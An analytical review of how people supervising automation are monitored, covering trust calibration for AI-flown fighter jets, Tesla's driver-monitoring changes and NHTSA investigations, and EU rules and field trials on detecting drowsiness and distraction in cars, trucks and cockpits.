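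Highland and colleagues acknowledge that the measures cannot yet distinguish appropriate trust from too much or too little. A pilot who spends 10% of glances checking the AI may be checking too little if the AI makes a dangerous mistake in one fight out of ten, and more than enough if it does so in one out of 10,000.

### Guiding the pilot's attention

In later flights, Iowa's laboratory looked for ways to help pilots balance monitoring the AI against their other tasks without adding to their workload. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, measured pilots' gaze, head position, workload, trust and performance on combat tasks during live maneuvers, with and without an "attention calibration system". With the system, overall task performance and trust increased, and workload decreased.

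The aircraft in this experiment really flew combat maneuvers, but the AI was simulated and only appeared to be in control. The results therefore show how pilots responded to flying that was presented as an AI's. A real AI may fail in ways the simulation did not include.

It is also unclear whether the increase in trust was an improvement. DARPA wants ACE both to increase pilots' trust and to calibrate it, but these aims conflict if pilots already trust an unreliable AI. Pilots could also do better on their combat tasks by checking the AI less. Researchers could test for this by planting mistakes in the simulated AI's flying and comparing how many pilots caught with and without the system.

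### When trust is too high or too low

*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) defines over-trust and under-trust by comparing the AI with the person who would otherwise do the task. P_auto is the probability that the AI succeeds, and P_trust is the person's estimate of it. P_man is the probability that the person succeeds manually, and P̂_man is the person's estimate of that.

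Over-trust: P_trust > P̂_man and P_man > P_auto

Under-trust: P_trust < P̂_man and P_man < P_auto

A person over-trusts the AI if they think it is better at the task than they are, but it is actually worse. If people judge their own ability correctly, P̂_man equals P_man, and the conditions simplify to P_trust > P_man > P_auto for over-trust and P_trust < P_man < P_auto for under-trust. The table applies these conditions to an imaginary pilot who has an 80% chance of completing a maneuver manually.

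| Situation | P_trust | P̂_man | P_man | P_auto | Who flies | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar position | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 | AI | Appropriate |
| Position the AI handles badly | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | AI | Over-trust |
| Familiar position, after a scare | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 | Pilot | Under-trust |
| Pilot who underrates their own skill | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | AI | Over-trust |

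In the familiar position, the pilot slightly underestimates the AI, but this doesn't count as under-trust because the pilot still makes the right choice. Relying on the AI in a position it handles badly lowers the chance of success by 20 percentage points, and taking over after a scare lowers it by 15.

The pilot who underrates their own skill has estimated the AI's reliability correctly but meets the conditions for over-trust. Taking over would still raise the chance of success from 70% to 80%. But a warning that the AI was unreliable wouldn't correct the pilot's mistake, which is about their own ability.

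With these conditions, a monitor doesn't have to measure trust directly. Okamura and Yamada infer that P_trust is greater than P̂_man if a person relies on the AI, and less if the person does the task manually. They suggest that a switch for turning automation on and off could provide this information continuously. The F-16s that DARPA and the Air Force have since modified for AI tests have such a switch, so the pilot can alternate between human and AI control.

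A fighter pilot may have a good reason to leave the AI in control even when it flies less well than the pilot would, because taking over means neglecting the rest of the battle. Okamura and Yamada propose multiplying P_man by a coefficient, γ, which is below 1 if the person would rather do something else. With γ = 0.7, the pilot's 0.80 becomes 0.56, which is less than the AI's 0.60 in the position it handles badly, so relying on the AI no longer counts as over-trust. With γ = 0.8, the pilot's figure is 0.64, so it still does. The choice of γ therefore partly determines when the monitor warns the pilot.

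### Warnings for people who rely on a drone too much

Okamura and Yamada tested their method online with a simulated drone that inspected roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants could either let the drone inspect the road or examine a photograph themselves. The researchers told them that people get about 75% of manual inspections right. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather, but after six checkpoints a thunderstorm began and its reliability fell to 50%. An on-screen indicator showed the drone's reliability throughout.

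During the storm, the software counted each choice of automatic inspection as a sign of over-trust. It warned participants when they made this choice for at least the second time in three checkpoints. Different groups received different warnings, and one group received none. The analysis covers the 116 of 194 participants who inspected at least 15 checkpoints in time.

| Warning | Manual inspections, good weather | Manual inspections, storm | Correct results, storm |
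|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Cartoon drone with eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| "This choice might not be a good idea" | 17% | 63% | 72% |

Participants who received no warning kept using the drone for 78% of inspections, even though they could hear the thunder and see the indicator drop. The increase in manual inspections was statistically significant in every group except this one. Okamura and Yamada think the written message worked best because it referred to the participant's choice, whereas the other warnings only signaled caution.

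The evidence that warnings improved results is weaker. The differences in the share of correct results were not significant, but the group with the written message had significantly higher sensitivity than the group without warnings. Sensitivity measures how well people and drone together distinguished roads with potholes from roads without them. The gain in correct results is about what the change in behavior would produce. Manual inspections during the storm were right about 86% of the time. Assuming 50% for the rest, doing 63% of inspections manually should give 0.63 × 0.86 + 0.37 × 0.50, or about 73% correct, and doing 22% manually should give about 58%.

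The software did not need a sensor to measure the drone's reliability, because the researchers had set it. It only had to infer the participants' side of the comparison from their clicks. In a dogfight, however, the AI's chance of success changes with the positions of both aircraft, and nobody knows it in advance.

### Measuring the AI as well as the pilot

SoarTech led the first phase of ACE's trust research. According to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human–AI Trust*, its team modeled pilots' trust from physiological data and the pilots' interactions with the system, and then planned to compare that trust with the AI's abilities. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) describes SoarTech's design for a pilot's head-mounted display, which the company built in virtual reality.

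The display showed whether the AI judged the aircraft's position to be offensive, neutral or defensive. It also showed the chance of winning within the next 30 seconds, such as 75%. A third party, separate from the AI, estimated this chance from the AI's past performance in similar situations. Another indicator showed the direction and force of upcoming maneuvers.

Pilots found the position indicator useful, though some wanted it only when they were on the defensive. The chance of winning was hard to calculate, and Taylor notes that the estimate has to be reliable to be useful. He concluded that it probably needs to combine third-party assessment with the AI's self-assessment, meaning the AI's estimate of its own performance, not of the pilot's state.

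Taylor's slides don't include a method for combining the AI's own estimate with a third party's, but an example shows why it could help. Suppose the AI has fought 100 times from positions like the present one and won 60. A third party that knows only this record would estimate a 60% chance of winning. Suppose also that the AI put its chances at 90% in 40 of those fights and won 32 of them (80%). In the other 60, it put its chances lower and won 28 (47%). Its 90% estimates were too high, but they still help distinguish good positions from bad ones. If the AI now puts its chances at 90%, the third party can use the record to correct this to 80%, a better estimate than either 90% or 60%.

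The method works less well in unfamiliar positions. If the AI had fought only ten times from similar positions and won six, the 95% confidence interval for its true chance of winning would run from about 26% to 88%. The third party would then have to depend more on the AI's own estimate, just when that estimate is probably least reliable.

A third party also depends on the AI's developers for data. Taylor reports that different developers' AIs did not produce equivalent data, so an assessor built for one might not work with another. The AIs also revised their assessments several times a second, too fast for a pilot to follow, so SoarTech had to slow down the display. Taylor points out that calibration sometimes requires telling the pilot to trust the AI less. A developer who wants to sell the AI may be reluctant to supply the evidence for that.

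### Letting gaze change what the system does

Some researchers have built simpler closed loops that respond to where a person looks, without estimating trust. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) tested one with 25 military students who commanded a simulated convoy-protection mission in which three semi-autonomous drones scouted for missiles. An eye tracker monitored their gaze on the main map display. If a student did not notice a critical change, such as the loss of a drone, within three seconds, the display highlighted it with a message, a color change or a flashing box. It showed no cue if the student was already looking at the right area.

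Students scored higher overall with the cues, but the improvement appeared only among those who had first done the mission without them. Practice may explain this. Suppose practice adds five points to a student's second attempt and the cues also add five. Students who got the cues on their second attempt would improve by ten points, while those who got them on their first would score the same both times. Alternatively, the cues may help only people who already know the task. The experiment had too few students to determine which explanation is right, and Jei and colleagues recommend repeating it with separate groups.

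In interviews, 88% of the students said they had not noticed the cues. Jei and colleagues see this as a sign that the cues were unobtrusive, and suggest that people can use information they don't consciously notice. But the cues were supposed to draw attention, so the higher scores are harder to explain if most students didn't notice them. The cues also did not significantly shorten the time students took to make their first decision after an interruption.

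An eye tracker can also have authority over the aircraft. Jimenez Cortes, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-Tunable Safety Barriers for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Specialized Aviation Missions*, had 21 people search for hostile ships in a flight simulator while an autopilot flew. Each hostile ship could damage the aircraft within a certain zone. To keep the aircraft out, the autopilot followed a control barrier function, a rule that limits how fast it can use up its safety margin, h:

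dh/dt ≥ −αh

Suppose h is the distance to the zone in meters and α is 0.1 per second. The aircraft can then approach at up to 100 meters per second when it is 1,000 meters away, but at only 10 meters per second when it is 100 meters away. In theory, it never crosses the boundary. Raising α allows a faster approach, so the aircraft can fly closer to the zone before slowing down.

The researchers made α rise while the operator looked at the main display and fall while they looked elsewhere, between a minimum of 0.1 and a maximum of 10. Missions took 229 seconds on average without a barrier, 367 seconds with α fixed at 0.1, and 241 seconds with the gaze-dependent barrier. Both barriers almost eliminated damage. The exceptions occurred when a participant chose a new destination at the edge of a zone while flying at full speed, and the software could not find a safe maneuver.

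The shorter missions don't prove that tracking attention helped. The gaze-dependent barrier was never stricter than the fixed one, so it would probably have saved time even if α had varied at random. The experiment did not include a fixed barrier with a higher α, which might have done just as well. Another useful comparison would control one participant's barrier with a recording of another's gaze. If missions were just as fast and safe, the benefit would not depend on tracking the operator's own attention.

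The measure of attention was also crude. The software classified operators as attentive whenever they looked at the main display, even if they were daydreaming, and as inattentive when they looked at the radio panel, although reporting hostile ships by radio was part of the job. These errors had limited consequences because the autopilot avoided the zones regardless of the gaze reading. A false alarm slowed the mission, and a miss allowed a faster approach.

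A monitor's error can do more harm if the monitor can take control from the pilot. The air-guardian system in Mobility Engineering's *AI Co-Pilot Enhances Human Precision for Safer Aviation* compares the pilot's gaze with a saliency map, which shows the parts of a scene that most influence a neural network's output. When the two diverge, the guardian takes control of the aircraft. The system therefore judges the pilot's attention by the network's. If the pilot is watching another aircraft that the network has missed, the gaze and the map will diverge, and the guardian may take control even though only the pilot has seen the danger.

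## Tesla's move from steering-wheel torque to a cabin camera

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, which means it steers within a lane and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to watch the road and step in when it fails. For years, Tesla judged whether drivers were paying attention mainly by torque, the twisting force of their hands on the steering wheel. For Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more capable Level 2 system, Tesla now relies in the US on a cabin camera that estimates where the driver is looking.

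### What a hand on the wheel shows

A hand resting on one side of the wheel pulls it slightly, and a sensor can register the pull. If the sensor registered nothing for a while, the car displayed a message asking the driver to apply some force to the wheel, then sounded chimes.

Torque is at least two steps removed from attention. It shows that something, usually a hand, is pulling on the wheel, and a driver with a hand on the wheel is somewhat more likely to be watching the road. But a driver can hold the wheel while reading a phone, and an attentive driver with a light, even grip may exert too little force to register. According to InsideEVs, an orange or a ball jammed into the wheel could satisfy the check in older Teslas.

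The torque signal also comes from a wheel that Autopilot itself is turning, so the design of the steering affects how much force a driver applies. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, compared Autopilot with rival systems and reported in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) that Autopilot resisted drivers who tried to steer, and that its steering switched off if they succeeded. The rival systems let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves. A Tesla driver therefore had to twist the wheel hard enough to register but not hard enough to switch off Autopilot's steering.

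NHTSA examined 55 crashes in which drivers had apparently canceled the automatic steering by accident while the cruise control kept the car moving. Forty-three of the crashes happened less than five seconds later. NHTSA did not blame the attention prompts for this, but Tesla had drivers move the steering wheel both to show that they were there and to take over.

Torque monitoring is close to self-assessment because, although the driver supplies the force on the wheel, Tesla's automation affects that force, Tesla's software interprets it, and Tesla sets the cutoff.

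### Crashes with hands on the wheel

NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021, after Teslas on Autopilot had repeatedly hit emergency vehicles stopped at the scene of earlier crashes. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) covers 16 such collisions. Where video was available, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. All 11 cars with more detailed data had registered hands on the wheel before the crash, yet none of their drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Nine of these cars gave no attention alert until the last minute, and four of them gave none at all during that final use of Autopilot.

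In a wider set of 43 crashes with detailed logs, NHTSA found that 37 drivers had their hands on the wheel in the last second. This is weaker evidence, because a driver who looks up too late may grab the wheel just before impact. The lack of earlier alerts is stronger evidence, because it means the cars' monitoring systems had registered these drivers as attentive while they approached a visible obstacle.

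NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes by the time it closed the investigation in April 2024. It could estimate how long the hazard had been visible in 109 collisions with something in the car's path, and in 59 of them the hazard was visible for at least five seconds. In 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. NHTSA concluded that drivers had crashed while meeting Tesla's criteria for engagement. It called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak monitoring with automation that drivers could use very freely.

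These records show that drivers could satisfy the torque check while failing to notice something plainly visible ahead. They can't be used to calculate the check's miss rate, because they include only crashes. Even if the check had caught 90% of lapses and every driver it warned had looked up in time, every recorded crash would involve a driver it had missed, just as if it had caught none.

### The recall and the review of the recall

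In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all it had on US roads. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla conceded that Autopilot's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in some circumstances, but said it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and was acting voluntarily to resolve the investigation. The filing describes the driver as the vehicle's operator, responsible for keeping hands on the wheel at all times and staying attentive.

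The remedy was a software update, which had reached 98.8% of the cars by January 2026, according to the totals in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). It enlarged the attention alerts on some models, increased monitoring just after a driver switched on Autopilot, and tightened the attention requirements near traffic lights and stop signs off the highway. Drivers repeatedly locked out for inattention lost Autopilot for a week. Drivers could also choose a setting in which turning the wheel canceled cruise control as well as automated steering, so the car slowed noticeably.

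NHTSA began reviewing the remedy just over four months after the recall. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in updated cars and the results of preliminary tests. In *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), NHTSA told Tesla that agency testers had covered the cabin camera and found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The setting that canceled both functions was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change it while driving. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the extra monitoring after releasing it.

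Philip Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, concluded from the letter that the recall had done little to solve Autopilot's problems, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*. The 20 crashes alone don't prove this. Six happened when a car lost traction, which better monitoring might not have prevented, and calculating a crash rate requires the number of miles driven, which NHTSA asked Tesla to supply. The camera test is better evidence about the monitor, but only for drivers who cover the camera and perhaps for those whose cars lack one. The recall apparently didn't change the timing of their warnings.

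### Hands-free driving under the camera

In 2022, Tesla said the cabin camera could detect inattentive drivers and trigger audible alerts (Insurance Journal, 2022). NHTSA asked that year how the camera affected the type and timing of those alerts, and repeated the question in its 2024 letter.

A camera is a more independent sensor than the wheel, and it can detect a driver who holds the wheel while looking at a phone. But Tesla used the change of sensor to drop the requirement that drivers keep their hands on the wheel. Since 2024, American drivers using FSD have been able to drive hands-free at any speed, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*. Tesla could instead have kept the hands-on requirement and added the camera check, which would have caught drivers who failed either one.

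Tesla then relaxed the camera's limits as well. In 2025, FSD version 13.2.9 became less sensitive to brief glances away from the road. The release notes did not mention the change, but after an owner noticed it, the Tesla vice-president in charge of the software called it "much needed", according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla eases driver monitoring system in latest FSD update*. In 2026, version 14.3.3 prompted drivers even less, and chief executive Elon Musk confirmed the change, according to Teslarati's *Tesla scales back driver monitoring with latest Full Self-Driving release*. The same update added a counter that rewards drivers for going longer without intervening, although a supervising driver's job is to intervene.

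In November 2025, Musk told shareholders that Tesla would effectively allow texting while driving within a month or two. In December, he said that version 14.2.1 allowed it depending on the surrounding traffic. If the car does relax its limit on phone use when it detects little traffic, it will also relax the limit when it fails to detect a stopped truck. Texting while driving remains illegal in 49 states.

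In *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14.2.1 texting and driving*, a writer for the enthusiast site Teslarati looked at his phone for about five seconds at a time, glancing up in between, and received no alert in light or medium traffic. Each attempt lasted no more than a minute, so the test gives only a rough idea of the limit. He recalled that version 13 had warned him for looking out of a side window for about as long.

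On September 10, 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the US transportation secretary to act on drivers who sleep in moving Teslas. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that he cited 43 videos collected by NBC News that appear to show such drivers, 17 of them from 2026. Videos posted online can't show how common this is, and some may be staged. But closed eyes should be among the easiest things for a cabin camera to detect, so even a few genuine cases would suggest that drivers can defeat the camera or that the car responds too slowly.

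Krishnamoorthi asked whether NHTSA had tested the safeguards with the camera obstructed, or with drivers in hats and sunglasses. Some owners cover the lens with a folded banknote, according to Soha's *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật*, a Vietnamese account of the letter. Krishnamoorthi also objected to a message telling drivers that the car has detected drowsiness and that they should stay focused with FSD, because a tired driver might take it as advice to switch FSD on. NHTSA had similarly raised concerns with Tesla that its messages recommended FSD to drivers who might be unable to supervise it.

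Tesla has since built this response into the car. Version 14.3.9 can switch FSD on by itself when a frontal collision is imminent or the driver appears distracted, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD changed its mind mid-intersection* (2026). Braking for a driver who hasn't seen an obstacle is useful. But if FSD then keeps driving, the car has responded to the driver's inattention by turning on a system that needs an attentive driver to supervise it.

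### The seller sets the threshold

Tesla justifies fewer reminders by saying that the automation has become safer. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) summarizes the company's figures, which count a collision as major if it sets off an airbag. Teslas using FSD travel 5.1 to 5.7 million miles per major collision, compared with about 2.1 million for Teslas driven manually with automatic emergency braking and similar features. Cars using FSD therefore go 2.4 to 2.7 times as far between major collisions, although drivers may use it on easier roads.

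Even if the comparison is fair, it describes FSD with a driver supervising it. Suppose FSD makes a mistake that would cause a major collision every 10,000 miles, and drivers catch 99.8% of these mistakes, leaving one collision every 5 million miles. If drivers became slightly less attentive and caught 99%, there would be one every million miles, which is a worse rate than that of the manually driven Teslas. A good safety record under one level of monitoring therefore can't justify less monitoring without evidence of how much the drivers contributed.

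Tesla has a commercial interest in issuing fewer alarms, because drivers notice every unnecessary warning and may complain about it online, but rarely know when a warning has prevented a crash. The company had loosened the limit before. In July 2023, with the Autopilot investigation still open, NHTSA (2023) ordered Tesla to explain a configuration that let some drivers go for extended periods without a prompt to apply torque. The agency feared that more drivers would try to activate it now that the public knew it existed.

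However, a monitor can also give fewer alarms because its software has become better at judging gaze, which reduces false alarms without missing more lapses. Tesla also has reasons to avoid crashes, which bring lawsuits and recalls. But an owner who receives fewer warnings can't tell whether Tesla has improved the detection or changed the cutoff for a warning. To find out, an outside tester would need to measure misses and false alarms before and after each update.

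Tesla uses a similar camera in Europe, but there a regulator decides in advance whether the monitoring is strict enough. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, explains that European authorities must approve a car before anyone can sell it, whereas US carmakers certify their own cars and the regulator checks them afterwards. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* bases its favorable safety judgment on "continuous and strict monitoring of the driver". In November 2026, RDW approved an update that warns drivers earlier and requires hands on the wheel above 130 kilometers per hour. A driver who looks away while the car performs a maneuver can receive a full violation immediately, according to Playtech's *Tesla îți cere mâinile pe volan peste 130 km/h în Europa*.

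RDW cautions that the American and European software also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't show which rules prevent more crashes. The comparison does show that Tesla can make the monitoring stricter when it has to satisfy someone other than its customers. Outsiders still have few ways to check the result. In *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised*, the European Transport Safety Council asks RDW to publish its safety evidence and a description of how the monitoring works.

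Companies that sell automation for other makers' cars can have this problem too. Comma sells an add-on device, with its own driver monitor, that gives more than 350 car models some self-driving ability. In September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into five crashes involving Comma's products, two of which reportedly killed three people, according to TechRadar's *Comma's self-driving car kit faces federal probe*. Some of the cars had hit stopped or slow vehicles in their lane, much like the crashes that began the Tesla investigation. The five crashes don't establish that Comma's monitor failed. But Comma, like Tesla, supplies both the automation and the driver monitor, and has the same reason to keep the monitor from annoying its customers.

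### Learning what the monitor accepts

Drivers also adapt to whatever threshold the seller chooses. They learn from each reminder roughly how long they can look away or leave the wheel alone, and what will make the message disappear. A driver can learn to satisfy a torque check by nudging the wheel without looking up, and the Teslarati test suggests an equivalent habit for a camera. If a driver repeatedly looks at a phone for five seconds and then at the road for half a second, they are watching the road about 9% of the time. A monitor that warns only after six continuous seconds of looking away would never warn this driver, but one that added up the time over half a minute would.

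The number of warnings is a poor measure of whether monitoring works. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly counts of its hands-on-wheel warnings, separately for cars with and without the recall update. If a driver received 40 warnings in the first week and 10 in the fourth, the driver might have become more attentive, or might have learned to nudge the wheel just before each warning was due. Researchers who don't work for Tesla could find out which by scoring video of the driver's eyes.

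## Fatigue detection in cars, trucks and cockpits

A driver can watch the road and still be close to falling asleep, so a monitor that checks only gaze direction will miss some tired drivers. European law requires separate warnings for drowsiness and distraction. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021), new models of car, van, truck and bus have had to detect drowsiness since July 6, 2022, and the European Commission's timetable extended this to every new vehicle on July 7, 2024. Regulation 2023/2590 requires a warning when the driver looks down for too long. According to a UK Government summary, it has applied to new models since July 2024 and to all new vehicles since July 2026.

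### What the two warnings must detect

The drowsiness warning relies mainly on how the vehicle moves. The system has to look for signs such as more weaving within the lane, or fewer small steering corrections and more large, sudden ones. Carmakers can add other signals, including physiological ones, as secondary measures. The driver can silence the warnings but can't switch off the monitoring, and the warnings return the next time the vehicle starts.

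Carmakers used these signals long before the law required them, according to TRL's *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring*. Volvo's Driver Alert, the first such system in a production car, tracked lane position with a forward-facing camera. Many later systems analyze steering, often along with journey length and time of day.

The distraction warning depends on where the driver looks. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023) define an area that begins 30 degrees below the driver's eye level and includes the lap and most of the controls. The system must warn a driver who looks there for longer than 3.5 seconds at 50 kilometers per hour or more, or for longer than 6 seconds at speeds between 20 and 50. At 130 kilometers per hour, a car travels 126 meters in 3.5 seconds. The area excludes anything in line with the windshield or windows,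 so the system doesn't have to react to a phone held at eye level.

To test the system, an approval authority has at least one driver stare at up to 14 kinds of target, such as a knee or the gear shifter, at two speeds. Unless the carmaker chooses otherwise, this driver wears no glasses or hat and has no beard. If a target produces no warning, the testers try it up to twice more, and the car fails only if it misses both retests. The European Commission allows retests because it considers some uncertainties inherent in all such systems. A camera that missed one gaze in five at random would pass the full set of 28 tests (14 targets at two speeds) about 80% of the time.

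Other countries are adopting similar rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026), countries in the UN's forum on vehicle regulations voted 35 to 0 in March 2026 for a distraction rule based on the European one. The forum also put forward a drowsiness rule for a vote.

### Sleepiness as drivers rate it

The drowsiness regulation sets its warning threshold on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, on which people rate their own sleepiness from 1 ("extremely alert") to 9 (fighting sleep with great effort). The system must warn a driver who reaches level 8 (sleepy, with some effort to stay awake) and may warn at level 7 (sleepy, but with no effort to stay awake).

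The carmaker tests its own detector, either in a simulator or on a road with a safety backup such as a second driver. At least ten people take part and rate their sleepiness about every five minutes. The regulation recommends muting the warnings during the test, because a warning could wake the driver before the next rating.

A warning counts as correct if the driver's rating just before or just after it is 7 or higher. The detector has missed an episode if the rating reaches 8 without a warning and is 8 or 9 again five minutes later. For each participant, the carmaker then calculates the detector's sensitivity, which is the share of drowsy episodes it caught.

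Average sensitivity across participants must be above 40% in a simulator, or at least 35% on an open road. Alternatively, the carmaker can show statistically that sensitivity is above 20% for 95% of drivers, with a slightly lower threshold on an open road. The Commission says it chose a "realistic and attainable" standard because the measurement is indirect, drowsiness affects people differently and the technology is immature.

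A detector can therefore miss more than half of drowsy episodes and still pass. The small sample also makes the result imprecise. If ten participants each had one episode in a simulator and the detector caught five, it would pass, but the 95% confidence interval for its true sensitivity would run from about 19% to 81%.

The regulation requires carmakers to minimize errors but sets no maximum false alarm rate, which makes the required 40% sensitivity easier to reach. Suppose a device ignores the driver and sounds an alarm at random, once an hour on average. If participants typically spend 40 minutes between first becoming sleepy enough for a warning to count and the end of the test, the device will go off during that time in about 49% of tests (1 − e^(−40/60)). Any earlier alarms would be false but wouldn't count against it. A sensitivity of 40% therefore doesn't by itself show that a detector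 responds to drowsiness. Other requirements should stop a random device, because the carmaker must document how the device's signal relates to drowsy driving, and the testers must run a check that triggers a warning.

Self-report also makes some episodes hard to score. If a driver's ratings go from 7 to 8 and then to 6, the carmaker excludes that test because the ratings are probably unreliable. Yet a driver who nodded off briefly and woke up refreshed might give these ratings.

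Carmakers can use another ground truth, such as EEG, eyelid closure or video ratings by at least three sleep experts, if they show that it is equivalent to the scale. Eyelid closure would be a poor choice for testing a detector that itself relies on an eyelid camera, because both would miss a tired driver whose eyes stayed wide open, and the test would not count the error.

### Losing the signal when the car steers

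A fatigue detector that relies on steering or lane position works only while the driver is steering. When the car steers itself, its software makes the small corrections and keeps the car near the center of the lane whether the driver is alert or asleep.

Suppose a driver's distance from the center of the lane typically varies by 20 centimeters when alert and 30 when tired, and measurement error adds a variation of 5 centimeters. Independent variations combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the detector records about 20.6 centimeters when the driver is alert and 30.4 when tired, or 48% more. If steering assistance removes nine-tenths of the driver's wandering, it records 5.4 and 5.8 centimeters, or only 8% more when tired. If the car does all the steering, the readings are the same in both states.

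When an automated system steers the vehicle, a fatigue detector based on steering data can no longer measure the driver, who has little to do and is more likely to develop passive fatigue. The detector is also no longer independent, because its data now describe the automated system's steering. A camera aimed at the driver's eyelids doesn't have these problems.

The regulations don't fully close this gap. The drowsiness regulation lets carmakers define situations in which the detector switches itself off. The distraction system may switch off while assisted steering is active if the assistance has an "appropriate driver monitoring system". The annexes don't define "appropriate" or set time limits for that monitor, which leaves the standard to other rules or to the carmaker.

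### Fatigue cameras in trucks

Trucking companies have used cameras that track drivers' eyelids for more than a decade. Seeing Machines sells one called Guardian, which alerts the driver with sound and vibration, and runs a monitoring center that notifies the driver's manager. The company's *Importance of real time in cab and external feedback in managing fatigue* (2025) promotes this service with a field trial that Fitzharris, Liu, Stephens and Lenné published in 2017.

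The trial used 2011–2015 data from one Australian trucking company. An infrared camera on the dashboard tracked drivers' eyelids, pupils and head position. When the software detected possible fatigue, a trained person at the vendor's monitoring center watched three seconds of video to decide whether the event was real. An event counted only if the driver's eyes stayed closed for at least 1.5 seconds.

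During the baseline period, the system recorded events without alerting anyone. In the next period, it sounded an alarm and vibrated the driver's seat. In the final period, the monitoring center also told the employer, who could speak to the driver, recommend a break or send a replacement.

| | No feedback | Alarm in the cab | Alarm, and employer told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue events per 1,000 hours of driving | 56 | 17.9 | 1.3 |
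| Trips with a fatigue event | 3.74% | 1.3% | 0.18% |
| Reduction from baseline, adjusted for hours driven | – | 66% | 94% |

The trial compared responses to the same kind of detection, so a better sensor doesn't explain these reductions. The monitor had no authority at baseline, some when it could warn the driver, and more when it could bring in the employer. For every 100 events at baseline, there were about 34 with the alarm alone and six when the employer was also told. A driver who hears an alarm may still feel pressure to deliver on time, but the employer can change the delivery time.

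The monitoring system also required stronger evidence to notify the employer, the more disruptive action, than to alert the driver. Drivers received every alarm immediately, including those the monitoring center later judged false, but the center notified the employer only after someone had checked the video.

The trial's design makes the size of each effect uncertain. The researchers compared successive periods without a control group, so other changes at the company could have contributed. The company already had strong safety policies, and it introduced new information about fatigue and health around the time of the baseline period. Only 16 trucks appeared in all three periods, although the reductions among them were similar, at 69% and 97%. The researchers also had no data on individual drivers, so they couldn't tell whether the same people had become less tired or the company had changed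 who drove.

Another weakness is that the same monitor triggered the alarms and measured the outcome. Some sunglasses block the camera's infrared light, and the system discards images in which it can't track the eyelids. If drivers who feared a call from their manager wore such glasses more often, the monitor would record fewer events even if the drivers were just as tired. The trial didn't record crashes or reaction times, which could have revealed this. Seeing Machines also has a commercial interest in the result, because finding a large benefit from alerting employers helps it sell its monitoring service.

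An earlier trial, *Real time feedback reduces incidence fatigue events heavy vehicle fleets*, followed 49 trucks at three South African companies for five months. Fatigue events fell by about 93% when the system began alerting drivers and employers. This is close to the Australian result for both kinds of feedback combined, but the two began at the same time, so the trial can't separate their effects. A stronger test would randomly assign trucks to the alarm alone or the alarm plus employer notification, and measure drivers' reaction times after their shifts.

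False alarms remain a problem in more recent fleet data. *Semantically-Enhanced Feature Extraction with CLIP and Transformer Networks for Driver Fatigue Detection* (2024) describes a large logistics company whose cameras reacted to frequent blinking and yawning and had a high false alarm rate. The researchers collected 25,000 videos from 4,851 vehicles in 2022 to train another model to tell real fatigue from false alarms. Such a model could do the work of the people at the Australian monitoring center, but it would be less independent of the first detector than a reaction-time test, because the model and the detector would both use images of the same face.

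A monitor can also be useful without catching every event. The National Transport Commission's *Heavy Vehicle Driver Fatigue Project*, an Australian study of work schedules, set its eye-based cutoff to produce few false alarms, accepting that it would miss some drowsiness. It treated alertness as substantially impaired when drowsiness events became twice as frequent as in alert driving. If a camera misses half of all events in both conditions, a true increase from 20 to 40 will appear as 10 to 20, which is still a doubling. The comparison works for evaluating schedules, but a driver gets no warning of a microsleep that the camera misses.

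### Tired pilots in automated cockpits

Airline pilots normally work in pairs, so one can notice when the other is struggling. Two proposals would weaken or remove this check. In reduced-crew operations, one pilot would fly alone during quiet parts of the flight, such as cruise, while the other rested. In single-pilot operations, one person would fly from takeoff to landing with automated assistance.

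Hamann, van Klaren and colleagues (2026), in *The state of the art in assessing mental fatigue in the cockpit*, review sensors that could monitor a pilot flying alone. They point out that such a pilot may not notice their own decline. A monitor could look for illogical control inputs, but pilots supervising a highly automated flight rarely touch the controls, so a gradual decline may not show in their inputs. Steering-based detectors have the same weakness in self-steering cars.

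In laboratory experiments, EEG has shown early signs of lapses. In one experiment that Hamann and colleagues describe, the brain's alpha waves strengthened up to 20 seconds before people made errors, which could be enough time for a warning. In another, people watched a clock hand and reported when it skipped a step, and their alpha waves strengthened about 10 seconds before they missed a skip. However, stress and heavy workload can produce many of the same signs, and an aircraft's vibration and electrical noise can distort the EEG signal.

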